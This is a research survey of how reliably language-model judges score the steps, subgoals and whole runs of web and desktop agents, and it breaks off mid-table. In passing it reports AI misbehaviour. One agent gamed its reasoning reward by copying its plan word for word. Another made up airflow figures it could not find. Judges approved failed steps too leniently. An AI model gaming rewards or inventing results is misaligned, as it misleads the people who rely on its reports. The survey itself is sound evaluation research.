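A program can also average the two kinds of score. *WebPilot* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, AAAI 2025) describes a web agent whose judge rates each action from 0 to 10 for how well it worked, and the resulting page from 0 to 10 for how promising it is. In the paper's example, the agent has to invite someone to a project and clicks "Members". The action gets 8 and the page gets 9, so the combined score is 8.5.

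The rule can change which subplan a program ranks higher. Suppose the completion score can take any value from 0 to 1, and the judge has scored two of the kettle agent's subplans.

| Subplan | Completion | Progress | Equal-weight sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the four-star filter | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Open the cheapest suitable kettle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

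The filter scores higher by the sum, opening the kettle scores higher by the minimum, and the two tie by the product. Plan-MCTS would have to turn the 0.5 into a yes or a no. The second subplan would then score 0.6 and win if the answer is yes, or score 0 and lose if it is no, so the program's choice depends on a verdict the judge is unsure of. When completion can only be 0 or 1, the product and the minimum always give the same result.

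Multiplying the micro-score by the macro-score gives the expected value if the first is the probability that the subplan succeeded, the second is the value of success, and failure is worth nothing. For example, if there is a 0.5 probability that the agent opened the right kettle and having done so is worth 0.6, the expected value is 0.30. But the macro-judge in Plan-MCTS scores the page the agent reached. A failed attempt should already have lowered that score, so multiplying by the micro-score counts the failure twice. A failed filter also usually leaves the state with some value. An agent with a 60% chance of success before it pressed a dead button still has nearly that chance afterwards. A reward of 0 is a sensible signal not to build on a subplan until the agent has repaired it, but it is a poor estimate of the state's value.

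A sum makes the opposite mistake, because it rewards completion even when the subplan makes no progress toward the goal. Suppose each score has a weight of 0.5. If the agent correctly filters a list of kettlebells, completion is 1 and progress is 0, for a total of 0.5. If the filter fails but the agent accidentally sorts the kettles by price, completion is 0 and progress might be 0.7, for a total of only 0.35. The sum therefore ranks filtering the kettlebells above sorting the kettles, while the product and the minimum both give 0 to each. The minimum also ignores the higher score, so two subplans with a completion score of 0.5 get the same result whether their progress scores are 0.6 or 1.0.

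Neither team reports comparing these rules. Some evidence from training suggests that a hard threshold can make a score harder to exploit. *Plan Before Search* (2026) trained an agent based on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and rewarded it for reasoning in line with its plan. When the reward was the raw score, the agent learned to copy the plan word for word into its reasoning, and training collapsed around step 90. With a threshold of 0.25, training remained stable. A search doesn't retrain the agent, but it does select high-scoring branches, including those the judge has overrated.

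### Keeping the scores apart

A program can handle completion and contribution separately instead of merging their scores. WebPilot adds two ratings together only to choose between actions within a subplan, and its judge makes both ratings in relation to the subplan, not the whole request. The researchers call this local optimization. A separate check decides whether the subplan is complete. If it isn't, the agent tries again with a written account of what went wrong. After each subplan, the planner accounts for contribution to the whole task by revising the rest of the plan based on what the agent has found, instead of giving a score. The researchers call this global optimization.

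This arrangement can handle cases that a single score would miss. In one task, the agent had to find the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user. It planned to open the list and then filter it, but found a more direct path during the first subplan. The completion check could then show that the remaining subplans were already done.

WebPilot succeeded on 37.2% of WebArena tasks using the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested its parts on 100 tasks that the full system had already solved. Without the component that checks completion, the system solved 86% of the tasks that involved finding information and 60% of those that involved changing something on a site. These figures probably exaggerate the component's value, because even the unchanged system might fail some of the tasks on a second run. The larger loss on the second group is consistent with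 the gate's arithmetic, since these tasks have more subplans that the agent can leave unfinished.

*Can We Further Elicit Reasoning in LLMs?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents CR-Planner, a system for difficult programming, mathematics and retrieval problems that separates the scores further. One critic, a small model trained to score options, chooses whether to reason, write a search query or retrieve a document next. GPT-4o or a search engine then supplies several candidates for that move, and a second critic picks the best. The two critics take turns until the system has an answer.

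In one example, the problem was to find the longest stretch of text without a repeated character. The first critic gave 11.2 to reasoning, 2.7 to writing a query and −11.6 to retrieving a document. GPT-4o then proposed three statements about how fast a solution could be. The second critic gave 13.1 to the correct statement and 2.1 to the higher-scoring of the two wrong ones. The two critics' scales don't need to match, because the program never adds or multiplies their scores.

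Li and colleagues trained both critics on pairs of options from tree searches that continued to a final answer, so both learned to prefer whatever helped in the end. One critic judges a type of move and the other judges a particular way of making it, but they apply much the same standard, so the second critic doesn't check completion the way Plan-MCTS does.

On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, CR-Planner solved 17.6% with specialized critics and 12.4% with one critic shared across all kinds of decisions, while GPT-4o alone solved 10.1%. The researchers attribute the difference between the two critic setups to the critics' size, since the 8-billion-parameter models had difficulty learning several tasks at once. Specialization might be unnecessary with a much larger critic. The critics added 7.5 points with GPT-4o, but only 4.6 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.6 with Llama 3.1 70B, as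 would be expected if a step's value depends on which model continues from it.

### Scoring against a checklist

Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, turn the question of contribution into a series of questions about completion. Their process reward model first writes a checklist of subgoals for the user's request. The training examples use broad items, so that two separate filters count as one subgoal called "filtering", and the agent can reach it by more than one route. For each action that the agent proposes, the model writes feedback and then judges every item as "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". With L items on the list, the score is

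r = (1/L) · Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 · P(In Progress)]

where the sum runs over the items and P is the probability that the model assigns to each label. Suppose the checklist for the kettle task has four items: find the kettles, filter them, open the cheapest and add it to the wish list. If the model is certain that the first is done and the second is in progress, and that the agent hasn't started the other two, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375.

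This score needs no separate gate for a broken filter, because the item for filtering should remain at "No" or "In Progress". But the score depends on having the right checklist. If it leaves out signing in, the agent gets no credit for opening the sign-in page, even though that step is required. Each item also has the same weight, even if one takes a single click and another takes ten.

The model scores an action before the agent carries it out. Kim and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries eight times to book a flight and can't get a refund for the extra tickets. Plan-MCTS, by contrast, scores a subplan only after executing it.

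To test the scoring, the researchers had judges rank an expert's action against four rejected ones. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 when the expert's action comes first, 1/2 when second, and so on. Random ordering would give about 46%. On the WebArena tasks, with text input only, a checklist raised GPT-4o-mini from 34.4% to 60.0% and GPT-4o from 59.2% to 69.7%, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 54.6% to 52.3%. The 8-billion-parameter version of Web-Shepherd scored 97.8%. All the judges used reference checklists supplied with the test, so these figures don't show how well they would do with checklists they wrote themselves.

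The researchers also used Web-Shepherd to guide a search on WebArena-lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the search succeeded on 34.55% of tasks. This was 10.9 percentage points higher than when GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, and it cost about a tenth as much.

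## How accurately do models judge single steps?

The error rates in the last section, 10% for wrong rejections and 20% for wrong acceptances, were assumptions. Measuring real ones requires runs in which people have labelled every step. AgentProcessBench, by Fan and colleagues, provides such labels for 1,000 runs by tool-using agents. Five models, ranging from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to GPT-5, each attempted the same 200 tasks. The tasks came in equal numbers from four benchmarks: HotpotQA, GAIA (web research), BFCL (calls to software functions) and τ²-Bench (serving a customer under a company's rules). Each message from the agent counts as a step, and a run has 8.5 steps on average.

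Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.767. The experts could consult labels from three language models, which may have influenced them. To check, a separate group relabelled 100 runs without seeing the models' labels and matched the original labels on 84% of steps. A judge with accuracy in the high eighties therefore agrees with the labels about as well as people do.

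### Two ways to count

The labels are the +1, 0 and −1 described earlier. The propagation rule applies, so later steps that depend on a mistake also get −1. Suppose the kettle agent doesn't notice that its chosen kettle has only 3.6 stars, and two judges label its run.

| Step | Experts | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for "kettle" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2. Filter the results by price | +1 | +1 | 0 |
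| 3. Open a buying guide that turns out not to help | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 4. Choose the kettle with 3.6 stars | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 5. Add it to the wish list | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 6. Tell the user the task is done | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Step accuracy is the share of steps on which the judge and the experts agree. Judge A agrees on four of the six steps (67%) and judge B on two (33%). First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge's first −1 falls on the same step as the experts' first −1. By this measure B is right and A is wrong, because A's first −1 comes one step late. If neither the judge nor the experts give any −1, the run counts as correct.

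Under the propagation rule, a judge that misses one detail can score several steps wrongly. For example, a judge that missed the 3.6 stars and gave +1 to every step would be wrong about steps 4, 5 and 6. Step accuracy also gives more weight to long runs, because it pools the steps of all runs, whereas first-error accuracy counts each run once.

### Results for 20 judges

In early 2026, Fan and colleagues gave 20 models the complete record of each run and asked them to label every step. These are the results for nine of them.

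| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, minimal thinking | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |
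| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

The best judge came within a few points of the 84% that the second group of people achieved. But a judge that approved every step would score about 63%, because the benchmark's statistics imply that this share of steps is labelled +1. Eight of the 20 judges, all from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, scored below that, at 60% or less.

Finding the first error was harder than labelling steps for every judge except the weakest. Fan and colleagues suggest that one early mistake causes others, and that judges can more easily see that the later steps are wrong than identify the source. False alarms also add up. A judge that recognized every mistake but wrongly gave −1 to 5% of good steps would have only a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of correctly identifying a first error at step 11. This fits the results for the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, where step accuracy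 fell by 4 to 13 points, depending on the judge, and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22.

More reasoning usually helped. It raised first-error accuracy by 10.8 points for Gemini and 5.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. But GPT-5.2's thinking version did worse than its chat version on both measures. The difference came mainly from the two benchmarks with long exchanges, where Fan and colleagues suspect the chat version's dialogue training helped.

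These figures come from judges that could see the later steps, although they were instructed to assess each step only by what the agent knew at the time. A judge that guides a search doesn't have those later steps, so its accuracy may be quite different.

### Leniency and neutral steps

Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of two judges, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and the thinking version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both gave +1 too often, Qwen more so. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled +1. The value of an exploratory step often depends on what happens next. If an agent shopping for a kettle opens a buying guide, the step is progress if the guide names a kettle that the agent later finds in the shop. The step is neutral if the agent never uses anything from the guide, but opening the same unhelpful guide three times is a mistake.

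The judges also overlooked small factual errors and rule violations buried in long messages, slightly wrong tool calls, and repeated attempts at an action that had already failed. They sometimes marked down a correct step because they read too much into a rule or applied a constraint that didn't exist.

Leniency is a serious weakness in a gate like the one in Plan-MCTS. But the benchmark's labels combine correctness with progress, so they don't show how often such a gate would wrongly accept a subplan.

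### Choosing among runs by their steps

Even when every step is labelled correctly, the share of correct steps can be a misleading measure of how well an agent performs. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent completed the fewest tasks of the five agents, yet a relatively high share of its steps were correct. On difficult tasks it tended to stop early, before it could build on its mistakes. For example, if two agents fail a task after the same two correct steps, one that immediately gives a wrong answer has 67% correct steps, while one that makes a mistake and spends seven more steps building on it has 20%.

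The number of correct steps has the opposite bias, because it favours long runs. Fan and colleagues tried both measures in best-of-N selection, with eight runs for each GAIA question. They also tried taking the first run that the judge considered successful, and a combined method that used step labels to choose among all such runs. Their reported percentages all match whole numbers of questions out of 53, so the test set was probably that size. The table shows how many questions the chosen runs answered correctly.

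| Judge | First run judged successful | Most +1 steps | Highest share of +1 steps | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 22 | 25 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 19 | 24 | 26 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25 | 20 | 24 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 30 | 27 | 29 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 30 | 26 | 29 | 31 |

The paper calls these models "generators" in one place and "step evaluators" in another, but reports the same figures for the combined method in both. The models almost certainly judged the same set of runs, because the paper gives only one result for majority voting (26 questions) and one for always choosing the best of the eight runs (41 questions).

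Adding step labels to the outcome verdict helped all five judges, but two of them got only one more question right. The largest gain, eight questions, was for a judge whose outcome verdicts were poor to begin with. With the combined method, only two judges beat majority voting by more than one question, even though majority voting just takes the most common answer and needs no judge. On GAIA, Gemini labelled 73.8% of steps correctly and DeepSeek with thinking only 60.2%, but DeepSeek's choices of run were right on three more questions. With 53 questions, that difference could easily be chance.

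The propagation rule had a larger effect. When Fan and colleagues had the judges assess each step independently, the combined method's score fell from 34 to 27 with DeepSeek's thinking version and from 31 to 28 with Gemini, but rose from 26 to 28 with the ordinary DeepSeek model. Propagation makes an early mistake count heavily against a run. This helps when the judge can tell which later steps depend on the mistake, but it also makes a false alarm more harmful.

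### Finding the error that sank a run

The error that makes a run fail isn't always the first one. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an error decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later actions to match, would have turned failure into success. If a run contains several such errors, they count the earliest. Suppose the kettle agent sets the price limit to 400, notices and corrects it, and later chooses the kettle with 3.6 stars. The first error is the price limit, but the decisive one is the choice of kettle.

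The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs by systems in which several agents take turns. Three experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They spent 23 to 31 hours each and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

A test published in May 2025 used GPT-4o as its main judge. When GPT-4o read the whole record at once, it named the agent that made the decisive error in 53.5% of cases, but it found the step where the error happened in only about 9%, which was worse than random guessing. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, it found the right step in 14.2% of cases. All methods had close to zero accuracy at finding the step in the longest runs, which had 93 to 130 steps. Reading everything at once was better for finding the error's approximate location in the type of system with longer runs, one of two types tested.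 There it came within five steps of the error in 43% of cases, compared with 34% for reading step by step.

Newer judges do much better on the same data. *Who&When* contains 126 runs of at most ten steps by automatically designed systems and 58 mostly longer runs by a human-designed system. In *FALAT* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 found the decisive step in 38.8% of the short runs and 18.9% of the others. Tracing which steps depend on which raised the best results to 46.0% and 29.1%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reached 50.0% across both sets of runs by filtering out irrelevant steps before the judge looked for the error. The same filter raised GPT-5's result by 13.6 points. But in *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), none of the systems tested, which included language models from nine families, found the step in more than 45.2% of the short runs.

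Papers on failure attribution, such as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), call the share of exact hits "step accuracy". This measure is closer to what Fan and colleagues call first-error accuracy, so a score of 45% in these papers isn't comparable with the 81.6% on AgentProcessBench.

More recent models still struggle with long runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in software and terminal runs that averaged about 30 steps. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led the agent away from any path to a solution. Six judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to find these mistakes. The best scores were 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on terminal tasks.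 People agreed with each other on the location far better than the judges agreed with them, with a kappa of 0.73.

These mistakes are worth finding early. After its first mistake, an agent went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs, and a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

Training judges on labelled steps helps considerably. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to find mistakes, and it outperformed all six larger judges. When Scout chose among several runs by an agent, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software tasks. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of their labelled runs, which raised its step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%.

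Training on outcomes alone helps less. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded three small Qwen3 models only for correct verdicts on whole runs. Their accuracy at finding the first error on AgentProcessBench rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points, a smaller gain than in mathematics. According to the paper, this is because agents often fail by omitting something, such as checking a kettle's rating, or by exploring without getting anywhere. There may then be no clearly wrong step to find.

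### One piece at a time

How a judge receives the record can matter more than which model is judging. The clearest evidence comes from *TRAIL*, a benchmark of 148 agent runs in which experts marked 841 errors. The runs consist of web research for GAIA questions and software repairs from SWE-bench. The experts attached each error to a span, one logged unit of activity such as a call to a model or a tool. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (May 2025) gave eight models the full records and asked them to locate and classify each error. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for 18.3% of errors on GAIA and 5.0% on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench records averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the models couldn't process them.

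A year later, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, 2026) had GPT-5.4 assess each span separately, with some context from neighbouring spans, and also score the agent's behaviour as a whole. They compared this with giving GPT-5.4 the full record in a single prompt.

| GPT-5.4's method | Flagged spans that contained a marked error, GAIA | The same, SWE-bench |
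|---|---|---|
| Full record in one prompt | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| Span by span, plus scores for the whole run | 82.3% | 86.0% |

Both rows use the same model, so much of the difficulty must come from searching a very long record. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o located decisive errors better when it read one step at a time. The judges in AgentProcessBench labelled whole runs in one prompt, so they might have done better with another method.

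However, the measure covers only the spans that the judge flagged. With about six errors per run, a judge that flagged only the two most obvious ones would score 100%. The methods also differ in more than the division into spans, since the second used detailed scoring criteria. The researchers work at Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software.

The labels have flaws too. Madvil and colleagues found a run in which the agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The experts assigned this error to the tool's span in some steps and to the model's span in others, so a consistent judge would disagree with some of the labels.

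In another run, an agent had to find the airflow figures for two items in a YouTube video and, after failing to find them, made them up. The experts marked four problems: an invalid tool call, the invented figures, poor searching, and repeated calls that got the agent nowhere. Judging single spans revealed only the invalid call and the invented figures, while judging the whole run revealed everything except the invalid call. The poor searching is hard to see in any single step because each search looks reasonable on its own.

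### Comparing the result with a stated expectation

Judging a step is easier if the agent says in advance what the action should do. *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, November 2026) uses this idea to make agents cheaper to run. The agent plans up to five actions at once and writes down the expected result of each, such as "the robot is holding the hammer". After each action, a verifier compares the expected result with what happened. If they match, the agent carries out the next action without calling the planning model again. If they don't, the agent discards the remaining actions and makes a new plan. The method skips the check for actions that only gather information, because their results are unpredictable.

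The verifier uses a simple measure of similarity between two passages when results are text, but it needs a model to judge images. In a test on 300 cases from a simulated household, Qwen3.6-Flash's verdicts matched the human labels in 202 of 232 easy cases (87%), in which the action had failed and changed nothing. They matched in only 44 of the 68 hard cases (65%), in which the action had succeeded and changed something.

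The paper's precision and recall match these counts exactly if every failed action was a mismatch and every successful one a match. On that assumption, Qwen3.6-Flash wrongly rejected 24 successful actions and wrongly accepted 30 failed ones. Only 44 of the 74 actions it accepted (59%) had worked. The overall accuracy of 82% is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust an approval when most of the actions being checked have failed.

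The checks were still useful. With Qwen3.6-Flash as both agent and verifier, planning several actions at once without checks lowered the average score in this household from 58.1 to 48.9 out of 100. With checks, the score was 59.5, and the agent's tokens cost 37% less than when it planned one action at a time. The verifier's mistakes often did little harm, because a wrong rejection only made the agent plan again, and a later check could still catch a failure that an earlier one had missed.

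Zhu and colleagues point out that a match doesn't show that the strategy is right, so filtering a list of kettlebells by price would pass the check even if it didn't help with the task. The check also comes too late to prevent an irreversible action.

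## Are subgoals and whole tasks easier to judge than steps?

Judges appear to do better on larger units. The best judge on AgentProcessBench labelled about 82% of steps correctly, and some judges of finished runs reach 95%, but these figures come from different agents, tasks and labels. OSWorld-Pro, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, allows a fairer comparison because people and judges assessed steps, subgoals and tasks on the same runs. It has 305 desktop tasks, 2,814 subgoals and more than 67,000 human labels. In September 2026, the researchers tested three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family as judges.

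### Four questions about each step

The judge had to answer the same four questions about each step as the annotators: which subgoal the step targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress toward it, and whether the step completed it. A subgoal is feasible if an agent that acts well from that point can still complete it, so a missing file or a broken menu can make it infeasible. A step completes a subgoal only if it is the first to achieve it in full.

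The scores for these questions are macro-F1 scores. For one answer, such as "infeasible", precision is the share of the judge's "infeasible" labels that are right, and recall is the share of truly infeasible cases that the judge finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", while micro-averaged accuracy pools all cases. Here "macro" and "micro" refer only to the averaging method, not to macro-judgements and micro-judgements.

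A judge that ignores the rarer answer gets a low macro-F1. The annotators considered the targeted subgoal feasible in about 85% of cases, so a judge that always answered "feasible" would be right about 85% of the time. But its F1 would be 0.92 for "feasible" and 0 for "infeasible". Its macro-F1, the average of the two, would be 0.46, or 46 on this table's 0-to-100 scale.

| Judge | Subgoal targeted | Feasible | Progress | Completed by this step | Final subgoal status correct |
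|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, maximum reasoning | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, no reasoning | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, maximum reasoning | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | 91.2% |

With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6-Sol came within about three points of the human reviewers on completion, but was 19 points behind on progress and 30 behind on feasibility. Luna, a much smaller model that cost a sixteenth as much to run, did almost as well as Sol on completion but far worse on progress. Accuracy therefore depended more on the question than on the model.

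The likely reason is that completion usually leaves visible evidence. If the kettle is on the wish list, the page shows it. Progress and feasibility depend on what the agent can still do. Suppose the kettle agent opens three menus and finds no filter for star ratings. The shop may have no such filter, or the filter may be in a fourth menu. The judge must also decide whether ruling out the third menu counts as progress. Wang and colleagues suggest that the progress and feasibility labels are more subjective, and the human reviewers agreed with the annotators less often on them.

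Different instructions may explain part of the gap. The annotators followed detailed rules, for example that rechecking a finished subgoal is not progress, and that a subgoal requiring a missing file stays infeasible even if the agent creates a substitute. The judge's prompt asked for a yes or no on each question but didn't include these rules, so a judge could reason well and still apply a different standard.

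The scoring method also inflates the scores for the later labels. A completion label is scored only if the judge was right about the subgoal, its feasibility and the step's progress. If the judge says that a step made no progress when it actually finished a subgoal, the error lowers the progress score but not the completion score. The human scores follow the same rule, so the comparison with people is still fair, but the completion score of 94.3 covers only the steps where the judge got the earlier labels right.

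### When more reasoning makes a judge too hopeful

More reasoning raised Sol's completion score from 67.8 to 94.3 but lowered its feasibility score from 67.5 to 61.9. Sol labeled the subgoal infeasible in 9.7% of cases without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning, compared with 15.3% for the annotators. Even if every infeasible label at maximum reasoning were correct, Sol would detect only a third of the infeasible cases, which would limit its macro-F1 to about 72. Longer reasoning may produce more ways in which the subgoal could still be possible.

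This weakness matters most when an operator wants to stop hopeless runs. The agents in these tasks took an average of 18.8 steps on each infeasible subgoal, compared with 6.2 on each subgoal they completed. A judge that reliably identified infeasible subgoals could prevent many of those wasted steps, but one that calls too few subgoals infeasible would let the agent continue on the ones it missed.

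As on AgentProcessBench, the judges could see the later steps, which a judge inside a search can't. They received the whole run, with up to hundreds of screenshots, in one request. If the agent eventually found the star filter in the fourth menu, the judge could see that the subgoal had been feasible all along. Wang and colleagues first tried judging one step at a time, but abandoned this because it required too many requests or took too long. They don't report how accurate the final judges would be without the later steps. The judges scored 61.9 and 74.7 with hindsight, and a judge inside a search may well do worse.

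### How combining labels changes accuracy

Sol correctly judged whether the agent had completed a subgoal by the end of the run in 94.1% of cases. This can't be compared directly with its average of 82.0 over the four step labels. The subgoal figure is accuracy, and a judge that called every subgoal complete would get about 65%. The step figure is an average of macro-F1 scores, which are usually lower than accuracy when one answer is rare.

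The step labels also contain errors that can't affect a subgoal's final status, because the subgoal counts as complete if the judge marks at least one step as completing it. Suppose the kettle agent produces a list of kettles under $40 in five steps and closes the filter panel in a sixth. A judge might label two useful steps unhelpful and mark the sixth step, not the fifth, as completing the subgoal. The subgoal would still correctly count as complete.

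Under the same rule, a single mistake can cause a failed subgoal to be counted as completed. If a judge has a 1% chance of wrongly marking each step as a completion, and the agent spends 19 steps on a subgoal without achieving it, the chance of at least one false completion is 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17%.

For each task, Wang and colleagues compared the share of subgoals the judge marked as completed with the share the annotators marked. Sol's estimate was off by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the human reviewers. In a task with nine subgoals, 7 points is about two-thirds of a subgoal. Sol judged 5.9% of subgoals wrongly. If errors in opposite directions often cancelled out within a task, the average error per task would probably be well below 5.9 points. It is slightly higher, which suggests that they rarely did.

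Errors can also multiply when a verdict requires every item to be right. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares a language-model judge with human labels on 120 finished desktop tasks, each with its own checklist. The judge agreed with people on 92.2% of checklist items but on only 95 tasks (79%), because one misjudged item can reverse the verdict. A program that directly inspected the application's state agreed with people on 97.3% of items and 113 tasks (94%).

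This affects how far one can trust rankings of agents. Wang and colleagues rank agents by the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal, with Sol as the judge. Sol judges 94.1% of subgoals correctly, so if its errors were independent, it would get every subgoal right in only 57% of tasks with the average 9.2 subgoals (0.941⁹·²). The rankings are probably more reliable than this, since errors tend to cluster in difficult runs and one wrong status doesn't matter if the agent clearly failed another subgoal. Still, Sol's accuracy on subgoals shouldn't be read as its accuracy on whole tasks.

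A judge can also use more discretion when combining the parts. *GUIDE* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a finished run into subtasks, each a stretch of steps with one purpose. Gemini 3 Flash judges each subtask as a success, a partial success or a failure and explains any errors. In a final call, it reads these diagnoses and decides whether the whole run succeeded. The researchers tested the method on 932 runs from an online-shopping platform, 345 of which people had labelled as successful.

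| Method | Accuracy | Successful runs recognized | Accepted runs that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call over the whole run | 85.6% | 84.1% | 78.6% |
| Subtasks, with a rule that any imperfect subtask means failure | 87.4% | 69.3% | 95.6% |
| Subtasks, with a final call to weigh them | 95.8% | 93.6% | 95.0% |

These percentages imply that the strict rule missed 84 successful runs that the final call recognized, and wrongly accepted only about six fewer failed runs than the final call did. According to Zhai and colleagues, the rule rejected runs in which the agent had failed a subtask and then recovered. Wrong subtask verdicts would have the same effect, and the study doesn't separate the two causes because it has no human labels for those verdicts. The study therefore shows that subtask verdicts can help a judge assess the whole task, but not how accurate those verdicts are.

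### Verdicts on whole runs

Early tests of outcome verdicts were disappointing, although judging an outcome seems simpler than judging a step. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 language-model judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents. The most precise judge, GPT-4o with a text version of the final page, reached 69.8% precision, so the agent had failed in about three of every ten runs that GPT-4o accepted. GPT-4o recognized 83.1% of the successful runs. In a sample of runs that two experts labelled, they agreed on 89.3%.

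Automatic checks written for each task had the opposite problem. Their precision was 83.8%, but they accepted only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. For example, a check might reject a run in which the agent found a different listing that met the request just as well. Success rates on web benchmarks that use such checks, including some in earlier sections, may therefore be too low.

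Some questions are hard to judge even when they're about the whole run. Lù and colleagues also asked the judges whether the agent had done anything unnecessary that could have side effects, such as buying an extra product. When GPT-4o mini flagged a run for this, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time.

Later methods improved on these results. In April 2026, Zhai and colleagues reached 89.2% precision on the same 1,302 runs with Gemini 3 Flash. But they don't report how many of the successful runs their method recognized on this benchmark, and a judge can raise its precision just by accepting fewer runs.

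In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) saw this trade-off when they tested an existing judging method, WebJudge, on 140 web runs, first with o4-mini and then with the newer GPT-5.2. The newer model wrongly accepted 7% of failed runs, down from 22%, but wrongly rejected 57% of successful ones, up from 33%. Overall accuracy fell from 72% to 64%. Their own method, also with GPT-5.2, assesses each requirement separately using the most relevant screenshots. It wrongly accepted 1% of failed runs and wrongly rejected 32% of successful ones, for an overall accuracy of 81%.

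The human labels are uncertain too. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the experts in the earlier benchmark had labelled successful and disagreed with eight of those labels. They also had people judge a separate set of 106 runs on whether the agent achieved the user's goal (outcome) and how well it carried out each part of the task (execution). Cohen's kappa between annotators was 0.53 to 0.57 for outcome and 0.36 to 0.45 for execution. The GPT-5.2 judge's agreement with people was similar, at 0.58 and 0.43. People therefore agreed more on outcome than on execution, even though both labels covered the whole run.

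Aghzal and colleagues made a smaller comparison in March 2026, using GPT-5-nano to judge both subplans and whole web tasks. They reviewed 50 verdicts of each kind and agreed with 41 (82%) of those on whether a subplan had achieved its intended effect and 43 (86%) of those on whole tasks. Each percentage has a standard error of about five points, so the difference is too small to show that whole tasks are easier to judge.

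Longer runs are harder to judge in one piece. In the online-shopping data, WebJudge's accuracy fell from 92.9% on runs of fewer than ten steps to 75.0% on runs of 50 to 80 steps. Judging the subtasks first gave 93.2% on these longest runs. Only 18.2% of them succeeded, so always answering "failed" would have been right 81.8% of the time. The percentages for the longest runs all fit a group of 44, in which case judging the subtasks first got eight more runs right than WebJudge did.

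### Longer blocks of proposed actions

All these judges could see the results of the agent's actions. A judge that must approve actions before the agent takes them cannot, and a developer has to decide how many actions the judge should review at once. Reviewing a longer block costs less per action and might show the judge how the actions fit together.

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) tested whether longer blocks of actions are easier to judge in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*. They took correct plans for customer-service tasks in a shop, such as exchanging an item, and made faulty versions by replacing one action with a wrong one that the shop's software would still accept, such as cancelling another customer's order. The judge saw a block of one, two, three, five or eight actions that ended with either the correct action or the wrong one. Longer blocks started earlier in the plan, and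 the judge didn't see the results of any action in the block. Because the two versions differed in only one action, the researchers could separate the effect of length from that of the error.

The table gives the results for three of the six judges tested in August 2026. "Caught" is the share of faulty blocks that the judge rejected, and "false" is the share of correct blocks it rejected.

| Actions in block | Claude Opus 4.8, caught | False | GPT-5.6-Sol, caught | False | Llama 3.3 70B, caught | False |
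|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
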